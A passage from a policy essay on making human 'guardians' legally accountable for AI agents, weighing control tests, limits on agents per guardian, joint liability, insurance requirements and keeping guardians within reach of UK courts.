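This is a serious objection to sponsorship for people, who need wages, homes and the freedom to leave a bad employer. It applies to an AI agent only if things can go well or badly for the agent itself. Nobody has shown that this is true of a kitchenware purchasing agent. If it were true of some future AI, its guardian would need to have duties towards it, and the AI would need a way to change guardians.

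But the people who rely on an agent already have interests. Suppose the trader can't qualify as a guardian and pays a specialist company to be one. In early December the company triples its fee and threatens to withdraw, which would cancel the agent's credential just before her busiest weeks of the year. The law should require a month's notice before a guardian withdraws, unless the agent is doing harm. It should also let her move the agent to another guardian without the first one's consent.

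### Making the name count

The simplest way to deal with nominees is to make guardians prove that they control the agent. The registrar could tell a guardian, without warning, to pause the agent within ten minutes and then restart it. Mawson would have failed this test, at least the first time. A better-organised nominee would ring the operator, who would pause and restart the agent for him, so the registrar should also check who pays for the model and who receives the money the agent earns. Nominees also have to be penalised sometimes. Credit Connect's *Four-year ban for director at companies linked to fraudulent scheme* (May 2026) reported the disqualification of a director who had failed to control two companies.

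A limit on agents per guardian would expose the most blatant cases. The South China Morning Post's *Revealed* describes a network in which 28 nominee directors fronted more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. With a limit of 20 companies per director, the network would have needed at least 1,075 nominees, and it's harder to keep that many people quiet.

But guardians in name only are cheap to hire. An operator with 10,000 agents would need 500 of them under the same limit. At the Consett rate of £200 for the first year, they would cost him £100,000, or £10 an agent. That might deter a spammer, but not someone whose agents each make £1,000. Under a flat limit, twenty price-comparison agents also count as more work than one agent running a chemical plant. To prevent overload, it would make more sense to limit the number of decisions a guardian has to review and the total damage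 her agents could do.

Joint liability works better against both nominees and scapegoats. If an employee is the guardian, her firm should owe the full amount too, and it shouldn't be able to recover the money from her unless she caused the harm deliberately. If the guardian is a stranger, whoever controls the agent or takes its profits should be liable alongside him. Once the factory found out about the trader, she would gain nothing from having hired the neighbour. But the factory still has to find out, and a careful fraudster will hide the payments, so joint liability works best on businesses with bank accounts, premises and something to lose.

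Requiring guardians to have a minimum of assets or insurance would keep out most people who sell their names for £50. Insurance is a much fairer requirement than assets. An honest trader with a small shop might be able to afford a premium, but a requirement to own £500,000 would stop her from using an agent at all. An insurer also has a reason to ask who really runs the agent, because it will be paying for the accidents. If a nominee lies to get a policy, the insurer should still have to pay the victim and then pursue the operator, much as British motor insurers generally have to pay people whom a dishonest policyholder injures.

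The guardian also has to be within reach of the courts. Tax Policy Associates (2025) analysed the UK company register and concluded that, on one researcher's measure of fraud, companies with only foreign directors were more than six times as likely to be fraudulent as those with at least one UK director. Foreign directors don't necessarily cause the fraud, since people planning fraud have good reason to choose them. But a British court can do very little to a director or guardian in Manila. Foreign operators could instead appoint a local firm that already has to check its clients under money-laundering rules, and that firm should owe compensation if it never checked who was behind the agent.
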